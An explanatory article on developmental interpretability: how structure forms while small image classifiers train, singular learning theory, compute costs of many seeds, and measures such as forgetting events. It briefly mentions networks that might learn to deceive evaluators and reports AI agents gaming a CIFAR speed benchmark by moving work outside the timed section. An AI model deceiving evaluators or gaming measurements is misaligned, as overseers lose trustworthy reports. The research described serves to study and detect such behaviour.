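# Developmental interpretability and the measurement of training in small vision models

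## What is developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It is a branch of interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal workings. Most interpretability researchers start from a finished network, but developmental researchers examine the same network many times throughout training and try to explain its final state by its history. The term can refer to any study of this kind or, more narrowly, to a 2023 research agenda that ties the idea to a particular mathematical theory.

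### How a small image classifier trains

The example here is a neural network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat, frog and truck. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 60,000 colour images. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces ten scores, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. A small classifier may have a few hundred thousand weights.

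The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over images. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.30. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

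Training lowers the loss by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The program draws a random batch of images, say 100, and calculates for each weight how the loss on that batch would change if the weight rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. Then the program moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w is all the weights together, ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size. With 100 images in a batch, one pass through the training set (an *epoch*) takes 500 steps, and twenty epochs take 10,000. Whatever rule the network ends up with for telling a cat from a frog comes from those 10,000 small adjustments rather than being written by a person.

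A *training run* is the complete training of a network from its initial weights. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of the run. Saving one every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run produces 101 checkpoints, counting the untrained network. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights. These networks often have nearly the same accuracy, but their internal workings may differ.

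Most image classifiers are *convolutional networks* or *vision transformers*. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A first-layer filter three pixels square has 27 weights, nine for each colour. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and updates each patch with information from the others, in amounts it computes from the patches' content. Researchers train both designs on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

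Researchers already know part of what forms inside such networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the modern work back to Zeiler and Fergus, who inspected the filters of a convolutional network in 2014 and found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. In 2020, Olah and colleagues built on such findings with a research programme named "Circuits", whose terms are still in use. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as an edge or a curve. A *circuit* is a group of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. For instance, units that respond to short edges at several angles might feed a unit that responds to a curve. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such features and circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory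 of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out its working assumptions: networks encode intermediate results as features, successive layers combine the features in circuits, and the circuits add up to algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

### What an analysis of the final weights misses

Suppose an analyst examines the finished classifier and finds a curve detector, a fur detector and a neuron that responds to little besides cats. The final weights don't show which formed first, or whether the fur detector could have formed without the curve detector. The analyst also can't tell by inspecting the weights whether the cat neuron is still useful or is left over from an earlier stage of training.

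A neuron is class-selective if it responds strongly to images of one class, such as cats, and weakly to the rest. Such neurons once looked promising for interpretability because each has an obvious label. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity while training a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the earlier layers, it then fell quickly for three to five epochs and settled slowly over the rest of the run. The researchers had thought it most likely that selectivity would rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does.

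On its own, that curve shows only that selectivity peaked early, and a neuron can become less selective while remaining useful. The argument that selectivity is a leftover also needs evidence from an intervention. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) intervened and found that selective neurons damage a network's performance. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite this finding and use the training curve to explain it, concluding that selectivity is a remnant of early training. An analyst with only the last checkpoint would have had good reason to conclude the opposite.

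The untrained network is also a useful checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues point to tests in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This happened with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. It happened again in 2025 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent internal activations using a few features from a large set of candidates. If a method finds "features" before any learning, some of what it finds after training may come from the images or the analyst's expectations.

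Switching off a neuron in a finished network can do damage without revealing the neuron's role, because the neuron may interact strongly with much of the network. Naomi Saphra, who has studied training dynamics since her doctorate, makes this point in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). The training record adds a further check, because a structure responsible for an ability ought to appear at about the same time as the ability. Her example is a language model that trains by filling in missing words. An internal structure that tracks syntax developed first, and immediately afterwards the model improved quickly on difficult points of grammar. Because the timing could have been a coincidence, Chen and colleagues changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it brought on the later improvement, as Biderman and colleagues relate.

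### The broad sense: Saphra's case against "creationism"

Saphra had made the general argument two years earlier in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She uses the title phrase for methods that examine a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She compares them to natural history before Darwin, when people explained an animal's traits by inventing a purpose for them. Observers thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was a generous host, and learned that it was being tricked only from the evolutionary history. Saphra thinks interpretability researchers are prone to the same mistake, because a pattern that a human can read looks like one that the network needs.

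She borrows from biology several other histories a structure might have. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may depend on something that had to exist before it, as a complex eye depends on simple light sensing. It may compete with another structure, so that one weakens as the other grows. Or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function. We would expect the checkpoints to differ under each of these histories, though the final weights could look much the same.

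In one example from her own research, she and her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently to new inputs. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss landscape (the loss as a surface over all possible weights). But one cluster might instead have consisted of slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. Comparing final models could not show which explanation was right. When the team looked at several checkpoints, they found that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. This supports the idea that runs became trapped, though some models did move to the better cluster.

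Her proposal is modest. Researchers should apply whatever analysis they use on the final checkpoint to several earlier ones as well. She acknowledges that causal claims still need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no history. She also writes that her proposal adds very little work, which is true where checkpoints exist. In the later interview, she complains that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints of large models, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Access to several runs matters to her method because she uses differences between runs as evidence. A link between a structure and a behaviour is much more believable if the two go together across many seeds, with everything else held constant, than if the evidence comes from a single network.

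By 2026 the broad programme had become more ambitious. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, want a science of training that lets researchers do three increasingly difficult things: predict a property of a model before its run finishes, intervene when a run is heading towards an undesirable result, and design training so that it reliably produces the properties they want. They count studies of circuit formation among the most promising work towards this, but say that most mechanistic interpretability still describes finished models.

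### The narrow sense: the agenda of July 2023

The name comes from Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, who published *Towards Developmental Interpretability* in July 2023, after a meeting between specialists in singular learning theory and AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. The authors acknowledged in a footnote that studying structure over training was not new and that Saphra had proposed much the same, but they added the mathematics of singular learning theory.

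*Singular learning theory* is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights give the same function. In many neural networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every output unchanged. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive; the resulting distribution is called the posterior. Watanabe showed that the posterior trades accuracy against complexity, as measured by the learning coefficient. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. So with little data, a simple and slightly inaccurate region of weight space can hold most of the probability, and past some amount of data, most of it can move to a more complex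 and more accurate region.

That jump is a *phase transition* in the strict sense. In machine learning, the term is often used loosely for any sudden change during training. The agenda depends on the authors' conjecture that most of the sudden changes in the literature are phase transitions in the strict sense. They reasoned that the geometry of the loss landscape governs both, though they acknowledged that a training run follows a single point through weight space and that physics has no phase transitions of a single particle. When they proposed this, they had checked the details in only one toy model.

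The working hypothesis, a separate claim, was that enough of a trained network's knowledge arrives in phase transitions for researchers to organise interpretability around them. The authors did not believe that all of it arrives this way, and they made testing the hypothesis an immediate priority. They were hopeful partly because several examples had already been published, including the formation of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Transitions should also be easy to find, since measurable quantities change sharply at them. And they might recur from one network to the next, much as every mouse is unique but its organs fit together in the same way.

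Developmental interpretability takes its name and method from embryology. A developmental biologist explains an adult body by following the main steps from the embryo, and the agenda was to explain a trained network one transition at a time and then put the steps together. The comparison only helps if the steps are distinct and few enough to list. The agenda's own list of ways it could fail includes transitions being too rare to matter or too frequent to sort.

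The researchers planned to build a library of examples "from vision to code" in the first six months. Each example would be a trained network already known to contain structure such as circuits. They would look for transitions during training using several measures, including the loss and the learning coefficient, and save checkpoints at those transitions. At each transition, they would try to sort the weights into those that change state, those that control the change and those that play no part. They would then apply ordinary mechanistic interpretability to the checkpoints and check the results against the structure already found in the finished network.

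The purpose of developmental interpretability was safety. A network might learn to deceive its evaluators, and tests of its inputs and outputs could miss this. The aim was to detect when a structural change happens, locate it in a subset of the weights and relate it to the structures already present. Even without a full explanation, other researchers would then know when and where to look, which is less work than searching a whole finished network. In the best case, developers could prevent a dangerous capability or an unwanted value from forming, or stop the run when they saw it begin. Intervening like this requires much more than detection, since someone would have to recognise a half-formed structure as dangerous before it had done anything.

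A largely favourable review beneath the post contains two foundational objections. The reviewer doubts that phase transitions should be central and would focus instead on generalisation, or how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The reviewer also notes that exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so a theory of ideal Bayesian learners still doesn't explain what SGD does. Hoogland has since acknowledged this second gap in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), where he described the Bayesian learner as an idealised model of SGD whose predictions researchers must test on real networks.

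### Who works on it, and how the emphasis has moved

Timaeus, a research nonprofit that worked closely with Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne, took up the agenda in October 2023. In a progress report of February 2024, it said that it had found transitions in small transformers that fitted the Bayesian definition but were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it would speak of "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. The hypothesis otherwise stayed much the same. The group still did not expect all structure to form in this way, but it now expected enough important structure to do so for the approach to be viable, and it was more confident in the agenda than at the start.

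A year later, the emphasis was on training data. Timaeus, by then eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025, described its work as "reading" a network's structure and "writing" it through the choice of data. It also noted that researchers can study development or use singular learning theory without doing the other, which is a fair reason to keep the two senses of the name separate. Hoogland explained the focus on data in *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), arguing that developers align models with the same methods that make them capable and that the main difference is the data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet sped up or delayed the formation of a chosen circuit in a small language model by reweighting its training data.

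In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team came together in a new nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its research approaches include singular learning theory, game theory and methods for supervising very capable systems. Resolution's founders write that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but cannot determine what behaviour to aim for. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant is for the whole organisation, with $108 million as a base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

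Outside this group, the field is loosely organized and its size is uncertain. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates 10 to 50 full-time researchers. It lists work by several teams with no tie to Timaeus, most of it on language models. The image half of the planned library has seen less progress. The results in the two Timaeus reports come from toy models, deep linear networks, and transformers that handle text, number lists or regression problems. Neither report lists an image classifier.

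## Why use small vision models rather than language models?

The main reason to use small vision models is that researchers can train many of them. Developmental claims, such as that a structure forms early or that a change to the data delays it, are about training runs, so the sample size is the number of runs. Saving more checkpoints from one run gives a more detailed record of that run, but it doesn't show whether the same thing would happen with another seed.

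If a researcher trains ten networks with different seeds and edge detectors appear before fur detectors in all ten, the order could still vary between runs. If it were reversed in a quarter of all runs, all ten networks would still show edge detectors first about 6% of the time. The same result in a hundred networks would be much stronger evidence, since even a 3% rate of reversal would produce at least one exception 95% of the time.

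Besides training with many seeds, researchers can use fast training to repeat a run with one ingredient removed (an *ablation*), or to change something at the first step and follow the effects through the whole run. If something interesting happens between two checkpoints, they can train the network again and save every step in between. Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full for vision. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) is the closest published version, but it concerns the accuracy of finished networks, and the rest of the argument is implicit in how researchers work.

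### How many runs an experiment needs

Suppose a detector appears at about step 1,000 of training, with a standard deviation of 200 steps across seeds. A researcher suspects that removing blurred photographs from the training data makes the detector appear 50 steps sooner. To test this, they train one group of networks, or *arm*, on the full data and another on the reduced data, then compare the average step at which the detector appears in each arm.

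With one run per arm, the comparison is close to worthless. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 283 steps (200 × √2), so even if the researcher is right, the result points in the wrong direction 43% of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the shift the researcher wants to detect. For a test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96, and the test would give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and the test would detect a real 50-step shift four times out of five. With σ = 200 and δ = 50, n is about 250 runs per arm, or 500 in total.

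On one graphics processor, 500 runs take 27.5 minutes at 3.3 seconds each, but almost 21 days at an hour each. The gap matters more when a researcher has several ideas to test. Comparing 250 runs of each of ten different changes with the same 250 unmodified runs would take 2,750 runs, or two and a half hours at the faster speed and 115 days at the slower one.

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so larger effects need far fewer runs. About 63 runs per arm are enough to detect a shift of 100 steps, while ten runs per arm can reliably detect only shifts of more than 250 steps. Fast training therefore matters most for small or rare effects, since a handful of seeds are enough to detect large, regular ones.

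### Training on CIFAR-10 in seconds

The figure of 3.3 seconds comes from Jordan, whose fastest method trains a convolutional network with 1.97 million weights to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. He estimates that a standard run of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, takes five minutes.

Jordan's own example is a change that raises average accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, when accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.14. He calculates that confirming the improvement takes 133 runs, which is 11.1 hours of processor time with the standard method and 7.3 minutes with his. This count is lenient because it matches a one-sided test against a baseline whose average is already known, and such a test would miss the improvement about half the time. Under the stricter criteria of the invented example,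 the versions with and without the change would each need about 770 runs. Together, these would take about an hour and a half with Jordan's method and more than five days with the standard one.

To compare two rules for mirroring the training images, Jordan trained 400 networks per rule in each of about two dozen settings. In one setting the average accuracies were 92.78% and 92.81%, and with so many runs even that difference was statistically significant.

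Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, tested how well AI agents can do AI research by asking three language models to speed up CIFAR-10 training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lowered the record from 1.98 seconds to an average of 1.828 seconds over 200 reruns, after the researchers excluded gains from tricks such as moving work outside the timed part of the program.

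The fastest training methods are awkward for developmental research because people who compete for speed don't care how natural the training is. Jordan's program computes the first-layer filters from the statistics of the training images before training begins and never changes them, so researchers can't use that layer to study how edge filters form. Fable's improvement was to start with images shrunk to 24 pixels square and enlarge them in stages, so a sudden change in the network might only reflect the switch to larger images. The runs are also very short. Jordan's takes 9.9 passes through the data with 1,024 images in a batch, which is about 480 steps, so a detector that takes 1,000 steps to form would never appear.

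The slower baseline in Jordan's paper suits the purpose better. It has no preset filters and reaches 94% accuracy in 45 epochs, or about 2,200 steps, which take 18.3 seconds. At that speed, the 500 runs of the hypothetical experiment would take two and a half hours. This seems a more realistic estimate than half an hour, and it is still very little time.

### What language models cost

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), from the research group EleutherAI, is the standard public resource for studying how language models train. It contains 16 models at eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints of each. Training the smallest model once took 510 A100-hours, enough for about 560,000 of Jordan's 3.29-second runs. Training a model with 410 million weights took 2,540 A100-hours, and training the largest took 72,300.

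Given how much compute this took, the team trained each model only once. Two years later, in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights, which made ten runs per size and added about 7,000 checkpoints. Their computing resources were limited, so they stopped at 410 million and used what they had for seeds and frequent checkpoints. If each run took as many GPU-hours as the original, the nine at the largest size would have taken a single A100 more than two and a half years.

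These comparisons exaggerate the gap, however. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than many experiments need. Programmers compete to train a language model of 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this took 45 minutes on eight H100 processors in early 2024 and 2 minutes 20 seconds (about 19 minutes of total processor time) by late 2025.

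| Training run | Processor time for one run | 500 runs on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to 94%, Jordan's fastest method | 3.29 seconds (A100) | 27 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 to 94%, Jordan's baseline | 18.3 seconds (A100) | 2.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 5 minutes | 42 hours |
| GPT-2-size model, speed record of late 2025 | 19 minutes (H100) | 6.5 days |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 510 hours (A100) | 29 years |
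| Pythia, 410 million weights | 2,540 hours (A100) | 145 years |

Someone with eight H100s could run the hypothetical experiment on a language model in less than a day, and smaller language models would take less time. Algorithmic tasks also need little compute. A one-layer transformer can learn addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and researchers can train as many of these networks as they like. They have also worked out the procedure such a network learns, which nobody has done for a whole image classifier.

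Small image models aren't the only models that take little compute to train, which weakens the case for vision considerably. But they learn from natural data not designed around a single rule, and they reach roughly human accuracy on it within seconds of training. An addition task has only one rule to learn, and a language model that trains as quickly as a CIFAR-10 classifier will be poor at language. Vision is the better choice for a researcher who wants thousands of runs on a task with some of the messiness of real-world data.

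### An experiment with 180,000 trained networks

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) took advantage of short training times to study how much the seed matters. He trained 180,000 ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs each at 4, 16 and 64 epochs, and included 60,000 untrained networks for comparison. Only the seed changed between runs of the same length. The longest runs took about 72 A100-seconds each, so if time grows in proportion to epochs, the whole experiment took about 1,600 A100-hours, enough to train the smallest Pythia model three times.

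Earlier work had suggested that the choice of seed matters quite a lot. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small ResNet with 500 seeds and found that the spread in accuracy did not shrink after average accuracy stopped rising. He concluded that a gap of half a percentage point between two methods could come from the seed alone. Jordan saw a similar spread, with his best network scoring 1.4 points higher than his worst after 64 epochs.

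He then tested whether the lucky networks were really better by dividing the 10,000 test images into two halves and checking whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 4 epochs they usually did. After 64 epochs the connection had almost disappeared, and networks in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

His explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Some test images are hard, and each network gets them right or wrong more or less as if by tossing a biased coin. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% another. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, should get both right, and 21.83% did. Coin tosses of this kind over the whole test set would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was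 0.149. Variances add, so what remains for real differences in quality is

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03

Jordan's more exact estimate of the variation in quality between seeds is 0.033 points for networks trained for 64 epochs and 0.52 points, about sixteen times as large, for those trained for 4. Fully trained networks therefore hardly differ in quality from seed to seed. Each duration had its own training configuration, so the 4-epoch networks are not early checkpoints of the 64-epoch ones. Someone would need to follow single runs to confirm that the differences between seeds shrink during training.

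Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated a real spread of 0.034 points on the usual test images. On a test set of sketches, the spread was 0.257 points. The networks must differ in some way that the ordinary test doesn't reveal, and Jordan could not explain why the difference appears when the images change. This is perhaps his most interesting result for developmental interpretability, because the checkpoints might show when the difference arises.

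Jordan confirmed an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much variation between runs as a new seed, although he found that this depends on the length of training. If a change at the first step has that much effect, using the same seeds to pair modified runs with unmodified ones will do little to reduce the number of runs an experiment needs.

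### Using checkpoints that others have released

A researcher can also use public checkpoints instead of training a model. Besides Pythia, van der Wal and colleagues list ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each, and 25 runs of the language model BERT, five of which have 28 intermediate checkpoints. Another team trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model with ten seeds but has not released the checkpoints.

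Using ten seeds, Van der Wal and colleagues found that training followed much the same course for every seed and model size. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, for example, and the internal representations of grammar and meaning became more stable after about step 10,000. They also found two outliers, both among the ten runs at 410 million weights, in which the loss suddenly spiked. Anyone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of studying an abnormal run. But two outliers aren't enough to show what makes a run go wrong. If 4% of CIFAR-10 runs failed in a similar way, an hour of training would produce about 40 examples.

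The timing of public checkpoints is also fixed. The Pythia team saved them at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads and several other known circuits form in these models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Only five checkpoints cover that period, and two billion tokens of training separate each from the next. Retraining the smallest Pythia model to step 5,000 to save more checkpoints would take about 18 A100-hours. One such run is feasible, but 500 would occupy an A100 for a year.

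Public checkpoints are most useful for observation and for interventions late in training. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some Pythia runs after making most of the pronouns in the data feminine, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark chosen for the purpose. They could start from saved weights and train only the end of each run, but changing the data from the first step requires a full training run.

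Studying small models of any kind also misses changes that happen only in large ones. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 training steps, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights became more accurate on questions whose terms were common in the training data. Smaller models mostly showed no such link, so training more of them would not have revealed it. Researchers also disagree about how far small image models can stand in for language models.

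### Reasons other than speed

Some interpretability work is easier with images. A researcher who wants to know what a unit responds to can look at the photographs that activate it most, or draw a test image. In a 2024 list of project ideas, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested finding a network's edge detectors by showing it inputs that consist only of edges. A researcher could use the same images at every checkpoint, turning an edge a few degrees at a time and recording how sharply each filter responds as training goes on. According to Apollo Research, edge features appear in convolutional networks, vision transformers and animal brains. The researcher therefore knows in advance to look for edge detectors, and for the curve detectors that later layers often contain. Language models have fewer such common structures, though induction heads are one.

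Labels also make it easy to tell when in training a network learns to recognise a class such as frogs. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has one recorded class, so the network's answer can be marked right or wrong, whereas most sentences could continue in many reasonable ways. However, people disagree with the recorded class for a fair number of these tiny images, since Andrej Karpathy estimated in 2011 that human accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 94%. The labels don't specify which features the network should use.

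Large networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and so might not need to represent several features in one. That would be a reason to use them despite their cost. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with human volunteers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and drew about 84 units at random from each.

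For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would give 50% correct. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With natural photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all nine models, and they scored no higher on models with more weights or more training data. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

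The score of 80% overstates how well participants understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. When the researchers repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, scores fell steeply. Participants had understood what activated a unit most strongly, but not how it behaved in general.

The study removes one argument for large vision models but doesn't quite make the case for small ones. It did not test a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its smallest network has more than three times as many weights as Jordan's, and all nine networks were suited to ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's. The study also looked at single units, so it would have missed a feature spread over many units.

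### When measurement costs more than training

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that using volunteers to test all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Testing them at twenty checkpoints would cost about $500,000, even if training the model cost very little. Automatic measurements can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, estimating the local learning coefficient requires new sampling at every checkpoint.

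The total time for an experiment is

N(T + KM)

where N is the number of runs, T the training time of each, K the number of checkpoints a researcher measures in each run, and M the time one measurement takes. Suppose a measurement takes a minute and the researcher makes twenty per run. For 500 runs of 3.3 seconds, the total rises from 27.5 minutes to 167 hours, almost all of it measurement. For 500 runs of an hour each, it rises from 500 hours to 667. Training was a thousand times faster in the first case, but the experiment as a whole is only four times faster. In practice the gap may be wider, because most measurements also take longer on a larger network.

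Even measuring test accuracy takes a lot of computation if it is done often. Each training step in Jordan's method uses 1,024 images, and training on an image takes about three times as much computation as only running it through the network, because the gradient must also be calculated. A pass over the 10,000 test images therefore takes about as much computation as three training steps, so a researcher who tested the network after every step would spend about three times as long on testing as on training.

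So the choice of checkpoints matters. Networks usually change fastest at the beginning of training, and researchers commonly save checkpoints often in the first few steps and then at growing intervals. Even researchers with plenty of checkpoints don't measure them all. Van der Wal and colleagues tested accuracy at 27 of the 154 checkpoints in each run to limit compute. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used 20 from each Pythia model, mostly at steps that double from one to the next.

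Saving a checkpoint takes far fewer resources than measuring it. At four bytes per weight, one copy of Jordan's network takes about 8 megabytes. All 480 steps of a run fit in 4 gigabytes, and 500 such runs fit in 2 terabytes, the size of an ordinary hard disk. If a run takes more than an hour or two, it makes sense to save many checkpoints, because recovering a missing one means repeating the run. It also makes sense to save runs from several seeds at the start.

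When a run takes only a few seconds, a researcher can save less data and repeat the run when a new question comes up. This requires recording the seed, but the seed may not be enough. Jordan's program lets the software choose the fastest routines, which can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If a single changed bit can alter the course of training, the repeated run may not pass through the same weights. A researcher who finds something odd in a run therefore has reason to keep its checkpoints.

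## What do a network's outputs show about what it learns first?

Predictions are the easiest thing to measure during training. A researcher gives the same images to every checkpoint and records the output probabilities, without looking inside the network. The records show which classes and images the network gets right first. If the researcher uses specially made images, they also show something about how the network gets them right.

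### Progress by class and by image

A CIFAR-10 classifier that gets half the test images right may be right about half the time in every class, or it may recognise five classes perfectly and the other five not at all. Accuracy by class separates these cases. But a network that answers "ship" to everything scores 100% on ships, so it also helps to count how often the network gives each answer.

The loss for each class can show progress that accuracy does not. If the probability a network assigns to "frog" for a photograph of a frog rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss on that photograph falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the network's answer is still wrong if another class has a higher probability.

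The same record for a single image shows when the network learned it. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly at steps 300 and 400, wrongly at step 500, and correctly from step 600 to the end. It first learned the image at step 300 and last learned it at step 600. The earlier step is partly luck, since a network that guesses gets a tenth of the images right. The later step depends on when the run stops, because the network might have misclassified the image again if training had continued.

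### Images that a network forgets

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted *forgetting events*, in which a network classifies a training image correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. Checking the whole training set after every step would have taken too much computation, so they checked each image only when it came up in a training batch, which makes their counts lower bounds.

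"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" calls an image unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. Across five seeds, 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images were unforgettable every time, compared with 91.7% for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way, which destroys local shapes such as the bar of a 7, lowered the MNIST figure to 75.3%.

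The forgetting counts were similar across seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89. To test whether chance could explain the counts, the team replaced the real updates with shuffled ones, and no image was then forgotten more than twice. So the images that networks forgot many times must have had something in common. Many looked unusual for their class. When the team gave 20% of the images random labels, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. A high count can therefore indicate either an unusual image or a wrong label. Some forgetting events may also have come from the training method, which showed the CIFAR-10 network a randomly altered copy of each image every time.

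Toneva and colleagues then retrained the network without the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10, and test accuracy hardly changed. Removing the same number of images at random clearly lowered it. The network seems to have learned little from the least forgotten images that it couldn't learn from the rest.

An image's forgetting count was only moderately correlated with how late the network first learned it (rank correlation 0.56), so both are worth recording.

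### Whether networks learn images in the same order

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained groups of networks with different seeds and calculated the share of networks that classified each image correctly at each epoch. If every network is 50% accurate but each has learned different images, about half the networks will be right on any given image. If they have all learned the same images, they will all be right on the same half of the images and wrong on the rest.

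The result was close to the second case. In 27 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the share for most images was near 0 or 1 within a few epochs. As training continued, images moved from near 0 to near 1.

The researchers ranked the images by averaging, over all epochs, the share of networks that classified each image correctly, so images that networks learn early score high. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate design, was 0.87. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

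This agreement is compatible with Jordan's finding that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Networks can agree on which images are hard and still differ by chance in which of those they get right.

The order in which images are learned depends on the type of model as well as the images. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple ones in turn, on CIFAR-10. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the neural networks. Neural networks also learned in different orders from one another when the images were artificial striped patches or photographs with random labels. A shared order seems to require both neural networks and data with some natural structure. The researchers could not say what makes an image easy, and found that the same image could be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

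### Simple statistics before complex ones

The order in which a network learns to recognise images doesn't show what it uses to recognise them. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks rely first on simple statistics of the data and later on more complex ones.

The simplest statistic is the mean, the average value of each pixel over all images in a class. If photographs of ships are bluer on average than photographs of deer, a network can tell them apart better than chance using means alone. The next simplest is the covariance, which measures how much two pixel values rise and fall together. More complex statistics involve three or more pixel values.

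The researchers motivate this order by expanding the average loss on a set of images around their mean μ:

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ(μ) Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) + terms of third order and above

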